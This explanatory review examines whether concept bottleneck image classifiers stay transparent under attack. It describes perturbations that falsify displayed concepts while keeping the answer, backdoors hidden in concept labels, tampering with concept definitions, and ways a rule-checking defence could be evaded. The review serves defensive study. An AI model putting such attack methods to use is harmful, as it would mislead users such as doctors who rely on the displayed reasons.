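# Do concept bottleneck models stay transparent when their concepts can be manipulated?

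## What does a concept bottleneck model show its user, and why should that earn trust?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that reaches its answer in two steps. It first predicts a set of named concepts, like "striped chest" or "bone spur", from an input such as a photograph or an X-ray, then computes the answer from those predicted concepts. An ordinary image classifier goes from pixels to answer through layers of unnamed numbers, so a user who doubts the answer has little to examine. A CBM gives that user a short list of reasons in plain words to read, dispute and change.

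Computer scientists had built models of this kind by 2009 to recognise faces and identify animals, but end-to-end networks, which learn the whole path from pixels to answer at once, soon beat them on accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the design with a small change to a standard network. They resized one layer to have exactly one unit per concept and added a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept. These models came fairly close to ordinary networks at naming bird species and slightly outperformed them at grading arthritis in knee X-rays.

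### Two functions and three ways to train them

Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)). The concept predictor g maps the input x to one value per concept, and the class predictor f maps those values to the answer. In the basic design, the input affects the answer only through the concept values, which is why they are called a bottleneck.

Training needs concept labels: annotations that state, for each training example, which concepts are present. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict the answer from the true concept labels. At the time of use f then receives g's predictions, complete with errors that f never met in training. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f on g's output, so f can adapt to those errors. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a combined loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is:

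loss = answer loss of f(g(x)) + λ × (sum of the concept losses of g(x))

The answer loss measures how far the model's answer is from the right one, and each concept loss measures how far one predicted concept is from its label. The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts relative to answer accuracy. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary network. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the knee data and λ = 0.01 for the bird data, in each case choosing the model with the best answers among those that still predicted concepts accurately.

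The jointly trained model named the wrong bird species 19.9% of the time, compared with 24.3% for sequential training, 24.0% for independent training and 17.5% for a standard network. All three kinds of CBM got about 3% of individual concepts wrong. Joint training recovers most of the lost accuracy because it can adjust the concept values to suit the answer. That freedom also makes the concepts harder to interpret because it encourages leakage, where a concept value carries information about the answer beyond what the concept's name says.

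### A knee with three concepts

A toy model makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a CBM grades one knee from three concepts: a bone spur on the femur (the thigh bone), a bone spur on the tibia (the shin bone), and a narrowed joint space between them. Call their predicted values a, b and c. The class predictor computes

score = 2a + 2b + 3c

and answers "severe" if the score exceeds 2.5. For one X-ray the concept predictor outputs a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and c = 0.1. The score is 1.8 + 1.6 + 0.3 = 3.7, so the answer is "severe". The user sees the words: spur on the femur, yes; spur on the tibia, yes; narrowed joint space, no; severe.

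A cut-off, usually 0.5, turns each concept's decimal value into a yes-or-no reading, called the displayed concept. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, count a yes-or-no concept as present when its value reaches 0.5. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, showed participants a blue box for each concept the model had detected and a grey box for each one it had not.

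The class predictor can receive more detail than the "yes" or "no" the user reads. A model with soft concepts passes on the numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged. A model with hard concepts rounds them first, so the toy class predictor would receive (1, 1, 0), compute a score of 4 and reach the same verdict. With soft concepts, femur values of 0.51 and 0.99 both appear as "yes", but the resulting scores differ by 0.96 points, more than a third of the threshold.

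The bird models of Koh and colleagues had a wider gap still. Their sequential and joint versions gave the class predictor logits, the raw scores that the sigmoid function converts into probabilities, and logits have no upper limit. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of about 2.2, and a probability of 0.99 to about 4.6. When the researchers gave the class predictor the more legible probabilities instead, the joint model's error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

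Real knee models are also more complicated than the toy example. Radiologists grade the concepts instead of marking them present or absent. Koh and colleagues used ten of these concepts, and their class predictor for knees was a small three-layer network, which does not reduce to a list of weights. For birds, they used a single linear layer, a weighted sum like the one above.

### Why trust "yes, yes, no, severe" more than "severe"?

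Writers on concept bottleneck models (CBMs) give three reasons to trust them, often together. They say that the displayed concepts describe the input correctly, that the model's answer depends on those concepts (a property called faithfulness), and that the user can correct the concepts. Each of these can hold while the others fail, and an attacker needs to break only one.

A CBM's concepts should describe the input correctly. If the toy model predicts a spur on the tibia, the tibia should have one. Koh and colleagues measured this as concept accuracy on images the model had not seen in training. They compared their CBMs with the usual alternative, an ordinary network with a small "probe" fitted afterwards to recover concepts from its internal numbers. On birds, the probes got about 9% of concepts wrong, three times the CBMs' rate. Koh and colleagues cautioned in a footnote that if the test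 images share the quirks of the training images, a model can still score well after learning an accidental association. Correct description also matters when the final answer is right. Sinha and colleagues describe a false reading of heavy bone-spur growth beside an unchanged severity grade, which could lead a doctor to prescribe expensive medicine or even surgery for a problem the patient does not have.

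Faithfulness is the benefit that sets CBMs apart from explanations added later. A probe can show that a concept is decodable from a network, but not that the network used it. In the toy model, by contrast, we know that the tibia spur contributed exactly 1.6 of the 3.7 points. But this guarantee applies to the numbers in the bottleneck, and it extends to the named concepts only if the numbers measure those concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) describes CBMs as routing decisions through a human-understandable layer and concedes in the same sentence that leakage undermines faithfulness. Some designs also add a side channel, which lets input information reach the answer without passing through the named concepts. Koh and colleagues discussed one as a remedy for an incomplete list of concepts, but warned that it would prevent a user from cleanly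 changing one concept at a time.

A user corrects the model by intervening, which means replacing a predicted concept value so that the model recomputes its answer. If a radiologist recognises the supposed femur spur as an image artefact, she can set a to 0. The score then falls to 1.9, and the answer is no longer "severe". She can also change the value just to see whether the grade depends on that one spur. Koh and colleagues caution that an intervention changes a value inside the model and nothing in the knee. If swelling merely accompanies arthritis, correcting the model's swelling value may still improve its answer, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the patient. Their tests of intervention replaced predictions with recorded labels, to simulate an expert who makes no mistakes.

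The displayed concept values can be false and still faithfully show what the model's answer depended on. If g outputs 0.8 for a tibia spur that is not there, the answer still depends on that value, so a user who trusts the display learns why the model went wrong but not that it went wrong. The values can also be true but unfaithful, when the decimals or a side channel carry the decisive information. The user can correct a false entry only if they can tell which one it is.

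The claims made for concept bottleneck models have grown since 2020. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists grounded explanations, targeted interventions and modularity as their attractions, especially in high-stakes fields covered by the EU's AI Act. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), which replaces the concept list with a written caption, also presents human intervention as a key advantage. The most ambitious claims come from a company, Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) build a concept layer into a language model, Steerling-8B, using a library of more than 33,000 concepts. They report that the score for each output splits exactly into contributions, and that the share passing through concepts grows with the computing power used in training. The rest passes through what they call the residual,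 so an exact split is not yet a complete explanation in named concepts.

Bogani and colleagues are less enthusiastic. They note that people assume these properties help users rely on a model when, and only when, they should, but that the evidence for this remains very limited. Their two user studies found gains only under certain conditions.

Zhang and colleagues compared CBMs with standard classifiers built on the same underlying network and concluded that interpretability and robustness are distinct objectives. Some people expect CBMs to be robust as well, and a result from Koh and colleagues seems to support them. They cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own kind of place during training and shuffling the places for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images and the joint CBM 48.2%, presumably because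 many species share each concept, so no concept is tied to one background. Koh and colleagues warned that the advantage depends on the choice of concepts and the kind of shift, and their experiment did not test deliberate attempts to fool the model.

### The pictures and labels behind the numbers

Most of the experiments use one of three datasets. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Each label came from a single crowdworker who was not a birder, and the workers disagreed about details such as whether a belly is red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues settled the disagreements by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept the 112 concepts that hold for at least ten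 species.

This cleaning can weaken the benefit of correct description. The label now describes the species instead of the photograph, so a concept predictor can be rewarded in training for reporting a beak that a branch hides. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe evidence that something like this happens. When researchers masked the part of an image that contained a concept, the CBMs still predicted values for it, with no attacker involved.

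"CUB" also refers to different set-ups in different papers. Zhang and colleagues used 15 concepts. Sridhar's *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) used 15 species and all 312 attributes, and Bogani and colleagues used two species of sparrow and six concepts. A success rate from one set-up does not carry over to another.

The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a medical study that began in 2002, follows 4,796 people aged 45 to 79, according to *Confidence-Driven Deep Learning Framework for Early Detection of Knee Osteoarthritis* (2023). Koh and colleagues drew 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients from it, each of one knee at one visit. Their model predicts severity on the standard Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which they reduced to four levels. Their ten concepts cover bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space, on the inner and outer sides of the knee. Radiologists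 use these same signs to assign the grade, so the step from concepts to answer is more natural here than in most applications.

The knee labels describe individual X-rays, which makes them clearly better than the bird labels, but they are incomplete. For patients who never reached grade 2 in either knee, the study's radiologists assessed joint space narrowing and skipped the other concepts. The researchers filled in the missing values with zeros, so for those patients "no bone spur" means only that nobody recorded one.

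*Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) introduced Animals with Attributes (AwA). The dataset pairs photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes, again assigned to the whole class. The attributes include stripes and hooves, but also properties that no photograph shows, such as whether the animal smells.

### Who could tamper with what

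A user who relies on the displayed concepts also relies on the labels, image and software used to produce them. Computer security has terms for the main ways of interfering with these.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model err. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, note that such changes are often invisible to people and can shift a network's prediction to any class. An attacker wants an ordinary classifier to give a wrong answer, but in a CBM the concepts can also be attacked. Sinha and colleagues altered images so that the model's predicted concepts changed while its answer stayed the same.

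Poisoning means tampering with training data to change the trained model. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Most backdoor attacks put the trigger in the input, for example as a mark in the corner of a picture. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CAT*, hid theirs in the concept labels, as a particular combination of concept values. They acknowledge the practical difficulty of obtaining an image from which the concept predictor will produce that combination when the model is in use. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Guarding the Gate*, propose a defence against the same threat.

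An attacker could also change the concept values directly instead of the image. Sridhar computes the smallest shift in those values that would change the answer of a linear class predictor, then argues mathematically how much the pixels would have to change to produce that shift. Sinha and Zhang also distinguish perturbations of the input from perturbations of the concepts.

The remaining opening for manipulation is what a concept's name refers to. Some CBMs learn their concepts without a fully labelled training set, using a method proposed by Kim and colleagues. It takes example pictures of a concept, such as stripes, along with unrelated pictures, and finds the direction in a network's internal numbers that separates the two groups, so whoever chooses the pictures determines the direction. The attack in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) makes faint changes to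 the example pictures, and images generated to visualise the altered concept still looked roughly like the original, apart from odd colours. According to *Concept activation vectors* (2025), the choice of unrelated pictures is rather arbitrary and leaves a similar opening. Other CBMs define a concept by a word, which CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, converts into a direction. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) covers this method. By the same logic, editing the word list can change what the concept responds to.

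| What someone tampers with | Who could do it | What changes | Work on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Annotators, data suppliers, anyone who can edit the dataset before training | The model, for every later user | *CAT*, *Guarding the Gate* |
| Input at the time of use | Whoever supplies or handles the image | The predicted concepts, the answer or both, for that image | Sinha and colleagues |
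| Concept values | Someone with access to the running software, or a user who intervenes | What the class predictor receives | Sridhar |
| Examples or text that define a concept | Whoever curates the example pictures or writes the concept list | What the concept's name refers to, in every image | *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, *Concept activation vectors* |

Some of these openings are more practical than others. Supplying an altered image requires no access to the model's software, though computing a good alteration usually requires some knowledge of the model. Label tampering requires access at the right moment, which may get easier as concept lists grow. Guide Labs, for example, used an automated annotator to label more than a trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, far more than any team could read. Changing the concept values directly looks like the least useful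 route, because someone with that much control over the software could usually change the answer too. The exception is the correction feature, which is designed to let every user change concept values. A dishonest user of the toy model who wants to hide a severe knee problem can set the femur spur to "no" and get a milder answer, along with a displayed list of concepts that supports it.

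## Can the displayed concepts be falsified while the answer stays the same?

Displayed concepts can be falsified while the answer stays the same, at least in the laboratory. When Sinha and colleagues tried to erase a displayed concept by altering an image of a handwritten digit, a bird or a knee, they succeeded about two times in three. Parts of the experiment are shaky, especially the evidence on how small the image changes were. The evidence for the underlying weakness is stronger, because a few lines of arithmetic on the toy knee model demonstrate it.

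### Holding the answer still

A changed answer would spoil this attack, because a surprising answer is what makes people look closer. Sinha and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a maximisation over δ, a change to the image x:

choose δ to maximise: the difference between the concepts displayed for x and for x + δ

while keeping: the same predicted class, and a change of at most ε at every pixel

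The pixel budget ε limits how much each pixel can change, which is meant to keep the alteration invisible. The attacker may alter every pixel as long as none changes by more than ε. The attack also needs a copy of the model, because it uses the model's internals to work out how each pixel affects each concept.

The attack comes in three forms. An erasure attack pushes a displayed concept below the 0.5 cut-off, removing it from the list. An introduction attack raises absent concepts above the cut-off. A confounding attack does both to make the new list as different from the old one as possible.

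Sinha and colleagues give unnecessary knee surgery as a motive for falsifying the concepts while leaving the answer alone. They argue that the attack is hard to detect because neither the picture nor the answer looks any different. A hospital that audits its model by comparing predicted grades with radiologists' grades would find nothing wrong, since the attack doesn't change the grades. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes the reverse attack, in which altered pictures change the answer but keep the concept predictions the same.

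### Five ways to be "severe"

In the toy knee model, the two spurs and the narrowed joint space had values of (0.9, 0.8, 0.1). The score was 2a + 2b + 3c = 3.7, above the 2.5 needed for "severe", and the display read "yes, yes, no". Suppose a faint change to the X-ray moves the values to (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). The score becomes 0.2 + 0.2 + 2.7 = 3.1, so the answer is still "severe", but every displayed concept has reversed and the display now reads "no, no, yes".

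An attacker can also keep the score unchanged. The values (0.4, 0.4, 0.7) give 0.8 + 0.8 + 2.1 = 3.7, which is the original score, and they too appear as "no, no, yes". A user who saw both the score and the concepts would still have no sign of the manipulation.

With soft concepts, an attacker can even make the model display "no" for all three signs while it still answers "severe", because the values (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) give a score of 2.8. Hard concepts prevent this, because the class predictor would receive (0, 0, 0) and compute a score of 0. But an attacker can still change which signs are displayed without changing the answer. Three yes-or-no concepts have eight possible combinations, and five of them score above 2.5: narrowing alone, both spurs without narrowing, narrowing with either spur, and all three signs together. An attacker who starts from any of these can switch to any of the other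 four, and the model will still answer "severe".

The number of alternatives grows very fast with the number of concepts. The 112 yes-or-no bird concepts have 2^112 possible combinations, about 5 × 10^33, but the model can only answer with one of 200 species, so at least one species must be the answer for more than 10^31 combinations. Nearly all of these combinations would describe implausible birds, but the class predictor still assigns a species to every one.

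This argument shows only that the class predictor f can give the right answer from a false list of concepts. Whether an attacker can produce such a list with a small change to the image depends on the concept predictor g. Since g is an ordinary image network, there is little reason to expect it to resist perturbations better than other image networks.

A class predictor that keeps its answer when the concepts change is robust in the usual sense, but its concepts are also easier to falsify without changing the answer. Zhang and colleagues found some indirect evidence of this. They used an image generator with adjustable concepts to switch attributes of a generated picture and see whether a classifier changed its answer. On birds, the number of switched concepts did not by itself account for how often the answer changed. Their explanation is that CBMs rely mainly on the concepts relevant to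 the task and are fairly insensitive to the others. On RIVAL-10, a dataset of ten kinds of animals and vehicles with 18 attributes, the answers hardly ever changed. They tested post-hoc CBMs, which are built on top of an already trained ordinary network, and they caution that their tests do not replace tests on pixels.

Concepts that matter little to the answer are the easiest to falsify. If the toy model had a fourth concept with a weight of 0.1, an attacker could flip it and change the score by at most 0.1. If the display gives every concept equal prominence, users cannot tell which concepts barely affect the answer and which determine it.

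Zhang and colleagues compare the work of Sinha and colleagues with a 2024 study by Rasheed and colleagues, who found that CBMs, particularly sequentially trained ones, kept more correct answers than ordinary networks under weak to moderate attacks. Both findings can be true, despite their apparent contradiction, because Rasheed and colleagues measured the answers, while Sinha and colleagues measured the concepts and deliberately held the answers fixed.

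### Digits, birds and knees

Sinha and colleagues ran their attacks on the bird dataset CUB, the knee dataset OAI, and ConceptMNIST (C-MNIST), a set of handwritten digits. C-MNIST has 12 concepts, one for each digit from 0 to 9 and two for whether the digit as printed has a curved line and whether it has a straight line. It is a slightly odd test case because ten of the concepts repeat the answer. If an attack erases "is a 4" while the model still answers "4", a reader can see the contradiction without looking at the image.

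They drew 500 random test images from each dataset and skipped those for which the model already gave a wrong answer or predicted the concepts poorly (for digits and birds, 60% or fewer correct). They trained each kind of model three times and averaged the results.

In the erasure test, the attacker tried to remove each concept that the model displayed for an image, one at a time. Under joint training, this succeeded for 67% of the concepts on digits, 66% on birds and 62% on knees. These figures are success rates for removing a single chosen concept, not the share of concepts that one altered image loses. A standard adversarial attack that ignored the concept scores removed 4%, 1% and 0%, so the effect comes from targeting the concepts and not merely from adding noise.

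Knee concepts are grades, so Sinha and colleagues had to define erasure differently for them. They counted a concept as erased if its value moved by more than 2 in either direction, which they thought was enough to shift a diagnosis considerably. An "erased" bone spur could therefore be one the model now reports as much worse. The model's answer is also a number, a severity grade, and the attack discourages changes to it but doesn't rule them out. The knee results show how far the concepts moved but not how far the severity grade moved, so "the answer stays the same" is a looser claim for knees than for birds.

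The introduction attack was less effective on birds. On average it added new concepts equal to 33% of the original number, while 92% of the original concepts stayed on the list. A bird with 30 displayed concepts would gain about ten false ones and lose two or three. On digits the figure was 114%, but a digit has only two or three true concepts, so that is about three false ones. The researchers did not run this attack on knees, where they consider every concept relevant.

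For the confounding attack, they compared the lists before and after using the Jaccard index, the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on either list. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. (Their appendix inverts the formula, but the reported values only make sense with the version given here.) On birds, the index fell to 0.20. The appendix shows that the attack mostly removes concepts: the altered image kept 31% of its original concepts and gained new ones equal to 13% of the original number. Our bird with 30 concepts would end up with 13, nine of them from the original list.

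| Training method | Erased, digits | Erased, birds | Erased, knees | List overlap after confounding, birds | Wrong species, no attack | Wrong bird concepts, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% | 0.20 | 19% | 13% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% | 0.23 | 24% | 7% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% | 0.25 | 21% | 11% |
| Joint with defence | 22% | 32% | 5% | 0.49 | 27% | 19% |
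| Hybrid with defence | 18% | 23% | 1% | 0.54 | 28% | 18% |

Sinha and colleagues measured these changes against the model's own earlier display, not the true concept labels. Their bird models got between 7% and 13% of concepts wrong before any attack, so some of the "erased" concepts were probably already false, and erasing those would have made the display more accurate. The 66% figure therefore measures how easily the list changes, and probably overstates slightly how often the list becomes less accurate.

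The majority vote on the bird labels also makes falsified bird lists easy to catch, because anyone with a table of species and concepts could compare the displayed list with the species named in the answer and spot most falsifications. Sinha and colleagues write that a missing concept is hardest to detect in datasets where images of the same class have different concepts. This is the case for knees, where two patients can have the same grade for different reasons. That is why a doctor would want to see the reasons, and no table can list what they should be. The attack would therefore do the most harm on knees, although it has been measured most fully on birds.

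### Is joint training really the weak point?

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts more vulnerable than sequential training does. Their explanation is that concepts learned jointly are more likely to be spuriously correlated with the answer. Joint training, unlike sequential training, rewards the unit for "black wing", for example, for responding to anything that helps to name the species, such as the shape of the head or the colour of the background. If a concept value responds to more parts of the image, an attacker has more ways to change it.

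The mechanism is plausible, but Sinha and colleagues did not test it directly, and their numbers support the general conclusion less well than the erasure results suggest. For the introduction attack on birds, the rates were 33% under joint training and 30% under sequential training. These rates do not show a difference, because results varied by four or five points across training runs. On knees, the confounding attack gave the opposite result, moving the concept values by 0.57 on average in the joint model and by 1.06 in the sequential one. Even the least affected concept moved more in the sequential model. Sinha and colleagues don't discuss this reversal.

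The joint bird model may also have been unusually weak. Sinha and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of 0.001 on birds, a tenth of the weight Koh and colleagues had chosen. Their joint model got 13% of the concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the models of Koh and colleagues. When a concept predictor is uncertain, its values are closer to the cut-off, so a smaller change can move them across it. Some of the gap between joint and sequential training could therefore come from this joint model's poor concept accuracy. Attacking a joint model trained with a higher concept weight would test this.

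Sequential training is not a defence. An attacker can still erase 56% of bird concepts and 54% of knee concepts, which is not much less than the 66% and 62% they can erase without it.

### Training on falsified images

Sinha and colleagues propose Robust Concept Learning (RCL) to defend their models. They blame the vulnerability on gaps in the training data. Even a dataset with many black-winged birds does not cover every size, shape and pose that a black-winged bird could have, and an attacker can exploit the cases the model never saw. RCL tries to fill these gaps. At each training step, it alters the images slightly to make the concept predictor as wrong as possible, then trains the model to predict the original concepts from the altered images. This is adversarial training, the standard defense against perturbations that change the answer, applied to concepts instead.

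The defense combines RCL with a hybrid schedule that trains the concept predictor alone for the first half of training, as in sequential training, and together with the label predictor for the second half, as in joint training. This reduced erasure to 18% on digits, 23% on birds and 1% on knees. On birds, the overlap after a confounding attack rose from 0.25 for the undefended hybrid model to 0.54.

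These are large improvements, but an overlap of 0.54 still leaves a lot of damage. In the appendix, the defended model kept 61% of its original concepts under the confounding attack, so the bird with 30 concepts would lose about 12 of them. The untargeted attack on an undefended joint model left a similar overlap, 0.51. The defence also did little against introduced concepts on birds, where the rate fell from 31% to 23% for the hybrid model, although the appendix gives 7% for what appears to be the same test. The defended model's erasure rate on digits also differs, at 18% in the main results and 22% in the appendix. These discrepancies don't overturn the overall pattern, but the exact figures deserve some caution.

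The defense reduces accuracy most on birds, where the defended hybrid model named the wrong species 28% of the time, compared with 19% for the undefended joint model. That is almost 50% more mistakes, which makes it hard to accept Sinha and colleagues' description of the errors of standard and defended models as similar. On knees, the typical error in the severity grade rose from 0.38 to 0.45, and on digits the error rate rose from 1% to 2%.

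The defence does even more harm to the concepts, which it is supposed to protect. The defended hybrid model got 18% of bird concepts wrong on ordinary images, against 7% for the sequential model. With 112 concepts, that is about 20 wrong entries per bird instead of eight. For birds the defence looks not worth using, because every user would get these extra errors and most would never face the attack. For knees, the typical concept error fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.53, and erasure almost stopped working. If the knee result holds up, the defence would be worth having in the one case where a false concept could lead to surgery.

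Sinha and colleagues tested the defended models with the same three attacks they had used on the undefended ones, and did not design new attacks for an opponent who knew about the defence. This matters less for adversarial training than for many other defences, because it has no hidden component for such an attacker to get around. The usual test would be a stronger search, with more starting points and different ways of scoring progress, to find out whether the attack failed because no suitable perturbation exists or because the search got stuck. That test seems necessary here because, on the knee data, the confounding attack moved the defended model's concept values by only 0.0019 on average, about 300 times less than in the undefended joint model. Adversarial training rarely works that well, so the search may have got stuck.

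The attack could also look weaker than it is because, for birds and digits, the search stops as soon as the predicted class changes. The defended model's answers may change more easily, given its higher error rate. If so, some attacks would end early and count as failures to falsify the concepts, even though they produced a wrong answer.

### How small were the changes?

The attack depends on the altered picture looking like the original. Research on image classifiers commonly sets a limit of 8/255, meaning that no pixel's brightness may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Sinha and colleagues used limits of 0.2 for birds, 30 for digits and 10 for knees, but they don't state the units.

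The attack formula restricts pixel values to between 0 and 1. On that scale, the bird budget of 0.2 equals 51 steps out of 255, more than six times the common budget. A change that size can be plainly visible, especially on smooth areas like sky. But the other two budgets make no sense on this scale, since a limit of 30 does not constrain a value that cannot exceed 1.

Perhaps all three budgets are measured in brightness steps. Sinha and colleagues hint at this when they explain that the bird budget is relatively low because bird images have so many pixels. The knee budget of 10 would then be close to the common 8, and the knee result would be good evidence of a nearly invisible attack. The digit budget of 30 would be large but not unusual. But the bird budget would be a fifth of one step, so saving the altered photograph as an ordinary image file would round the changes away, and an attacker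 would have to feed unrounded numbers straight into the model.

The bird result is therefore weaker than it looks, because the change was either large enough that someone might notice it or too small to survive in a normal image file. It is hard to tell which, because the reported settings don't fit the results. The steps that the appendix lists for the erasure attack add up to less than any of the three budgets, so the budgets should never have limited the attack. Yet success rose when Sinha and colleagues raised them, from 65% to 99% on birds when they doubled the budget to 0.4, and from 62% to 74% on knees when they doubled it to 20. They report no smaller budget for birds, but they do for digits, where a budget of 10 still erased 53% of the concepts.

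They acknowledge that larger budgets make the changes easier to see, and they print example images, but they did not ask anyone to compare the originals with the altered versions or show the falsified displays to any user. They claim that an erased concept would puzzle an analyst and that a false bone spur could lead to surgery. These are reasonable guesses about people, but the experiments measured only models.

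### Do newer models resist?

Nobody seems to have exactly repeated these experiments on newer kinds of CBM in published work. When Sinha and Zhang reviewed the field in 2025, their table of vulnerabilities included only one systematic study of adversarial robustness, which Sinha had led. They also compared ten designs and described only two as robust to perturbations. Both are types of concept embedding model, which represents each concept with two vectors, one for its presence and one for its absence, instead of a single number. In 2026 Sridhar still described the concept layer as a "previously unexplored attack surface", which is unfair to the earlier work but suggests that it had received little attention.

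*Birds look like cars* (2025) claims that CBMs cannot be fooled by manipulating concepts because their training is stricter, but it considers a different attack from the one Sinha and colleagues describe. It compares CBMs with prototype networks, which explain an answer by pointing to learned example patches ("this part looks like that part of a training image"). An attacker fools these networks by manipulating the prototypes themselves. Concepts in a CBM are harder to swap out this way because training ties each one to a label. This protects what the concepts mean in the model, but it doesn't stop someone from altering the input. The paper also suggests that named concepts should make backdoors easier to discover, because people can compare them with the image. The same could be true of falsified displays, if someone makes that comparison.

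*Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a repetition. It applies erasure, introduction and confounding attacks to eight kinds of CBM, with budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32, presumably in brightness steps. The eight include the original design, the post-hoc CBM, and the Label-free CBM, which needs no human concept labels because a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP scores the images against them. No one has come closer to testing the attack on CBMs built with vision-language models.

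They mainly scored how well the displayed concepts obeyed a set of logical rules, such as which concepts go with which species, whereas Sinha and colleagues counted how many concepts changed. On birds, the original CBM scored 96 without an attack, 77 at a budget of 8 and 39 at a budget of 32. The Label-free CBM scored 96, 77 and 41, and the post-hoc CBM's scores were also close to the original's. The best of the newer designs, an energy-based CBM that scores how well the image, concepts and answer fit together, still fell from 96 to 65 at the largest budget. If the units are what they seem, the result at 8 fills the gap that Sinha and colleagues left by showing that the common budget substantially distorts the displayed concepts on birds, though it doesn't ruin them.

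The answers barely changed in these tests, which is the goal of the attacks. However, all the models named the right species only about 60% of the time, well below the 80% that Koh and colleagues reached, so these were not the best possible CBMs for the task.

Li and colleagues also retrained all eight models with adversarial training, the same kind of defence as RCL. It helped against the perturbation used in training. At a budget of 32, the Label-free CBM's score rose from 41 to 79. Against a perturbation not used in training, the score was 42, almost the same as with no defence, and the pattern was similar for most of the other models. Sinha and colleagues tested RCL with the same style of perturbation that it trains on, so their success rates may not hold for other perturbations.

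As an alternative, Li and colleagues check the display for contradictions while the model is in use. Their system, AGAIN, starts with rules that say that two concepts always or never occur together, or that a concept always or never goes with a certain answer. Each rule i has a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for how reliable it is. For each display, the system adds up the weights of the rules that hold. Call this total S, and call the total when every rule holds S_max. The display passes if

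exp(S) > ∂ × exp(S_max)

where ∂ is a strictness setting between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms of both sides shows what this means in practice: the weights of the broken rules must add up to less than ln(1/∂). With ∂ = 0.5 the allowance is about 0.69, so a single broken rule with a weight of 0.9 raises the alarm and one with a weight of 0.3 does not. When a display fails, the system looks for the concept changes that would repair the most rule weight, makes them, and recomputes the answer.

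AGAIN kept its rule score above 90 on birds at every budget, though a system that enforces the rules should score well on this measure. Agreement with the true concept labels is more informative. At a budget of 32 with an unfamiliar perturbation, AGAIN got 94% of the concepts right, compared with about 80% for the original CBM with adversarial training. It also showed no visible drop in accuracy when there was no attack.

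The bird data also make this defence look better than it is. Each species has exactly one correct list of concepts, so rules that connect concepts to species nearly determine the list, and the system can restore it from the answer alone. Li and colleagues assume that the attack leaves the answer unchanged, so the system always works from the right species. They report similar success on hospital records, but they did not test an attacker who knows the rules and picks a false list that obeys them. Such an attacker could easily succeed in the toy knee model, where the falsified display of "no, no, yes, severe" breaks no rule because a knee with a narrowed joint space and no bone spurs does count as severe.

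## How far must the concepts move before the answer changes?

Sinha and colleagues changed the concepts but kept the answer the same. To change the answer, an attacker has to move the concept values a minimum distance. For a linear class predictor, a short formula gives that distance exactly. In the toy knee model it is about 0.3, on a scale where each concept runs from 0 to 1. Sridhar built a defence on the same formula and reported that it made the distance thousands of times longer, but simple arithmetic shows that this figure can't be right. Studies that compare CBMs with ordinary networks also have found no dependable advantage for the bottleneck.

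### The margin divided by the length of the weights

A linear class predictor scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the concept values plus a constant. To replace the current answer with a rival, an attacker must close the gap between the two answers' scores, called the margin. Only the difference between the two answers' weights matters, because a concept that has the same weight for both moves both scores by the same amount.

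Call the margin m and the list of weight differences w. The length of a list of numbers, written ‖w‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary distance extended to many dimensions. If the concept values change by δ, the margin changes by the sum of each weight difference times the change in its concept. Among all changes of a given length, the one that points directly against w reduces the margin most, by the length of δ times ‖w‖. The smallest change that closes the margin is therefore

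smallest change = m / ‖w‖

With several rival classes, the attacker does this calculation for each one and picks the nearest. The result is standard for linear classifiers, and *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) restates it.

In the toy knee model, the concept values (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) gave a score of 3.7, which is 1.2 above the threshold of 2.5. The weights are 2, 2 and 3, so the weight vector has length √(4 + 4 + 9) = √17 ≈ 4.12, and the smallest change that brings the score down to the threshold is 1.2 / 4.12 ≈ 0.29. It lowers each bone spur value by 0.14 and the narrowed joint space value by 0.21, to about (0.76, 0.66, −0.11).

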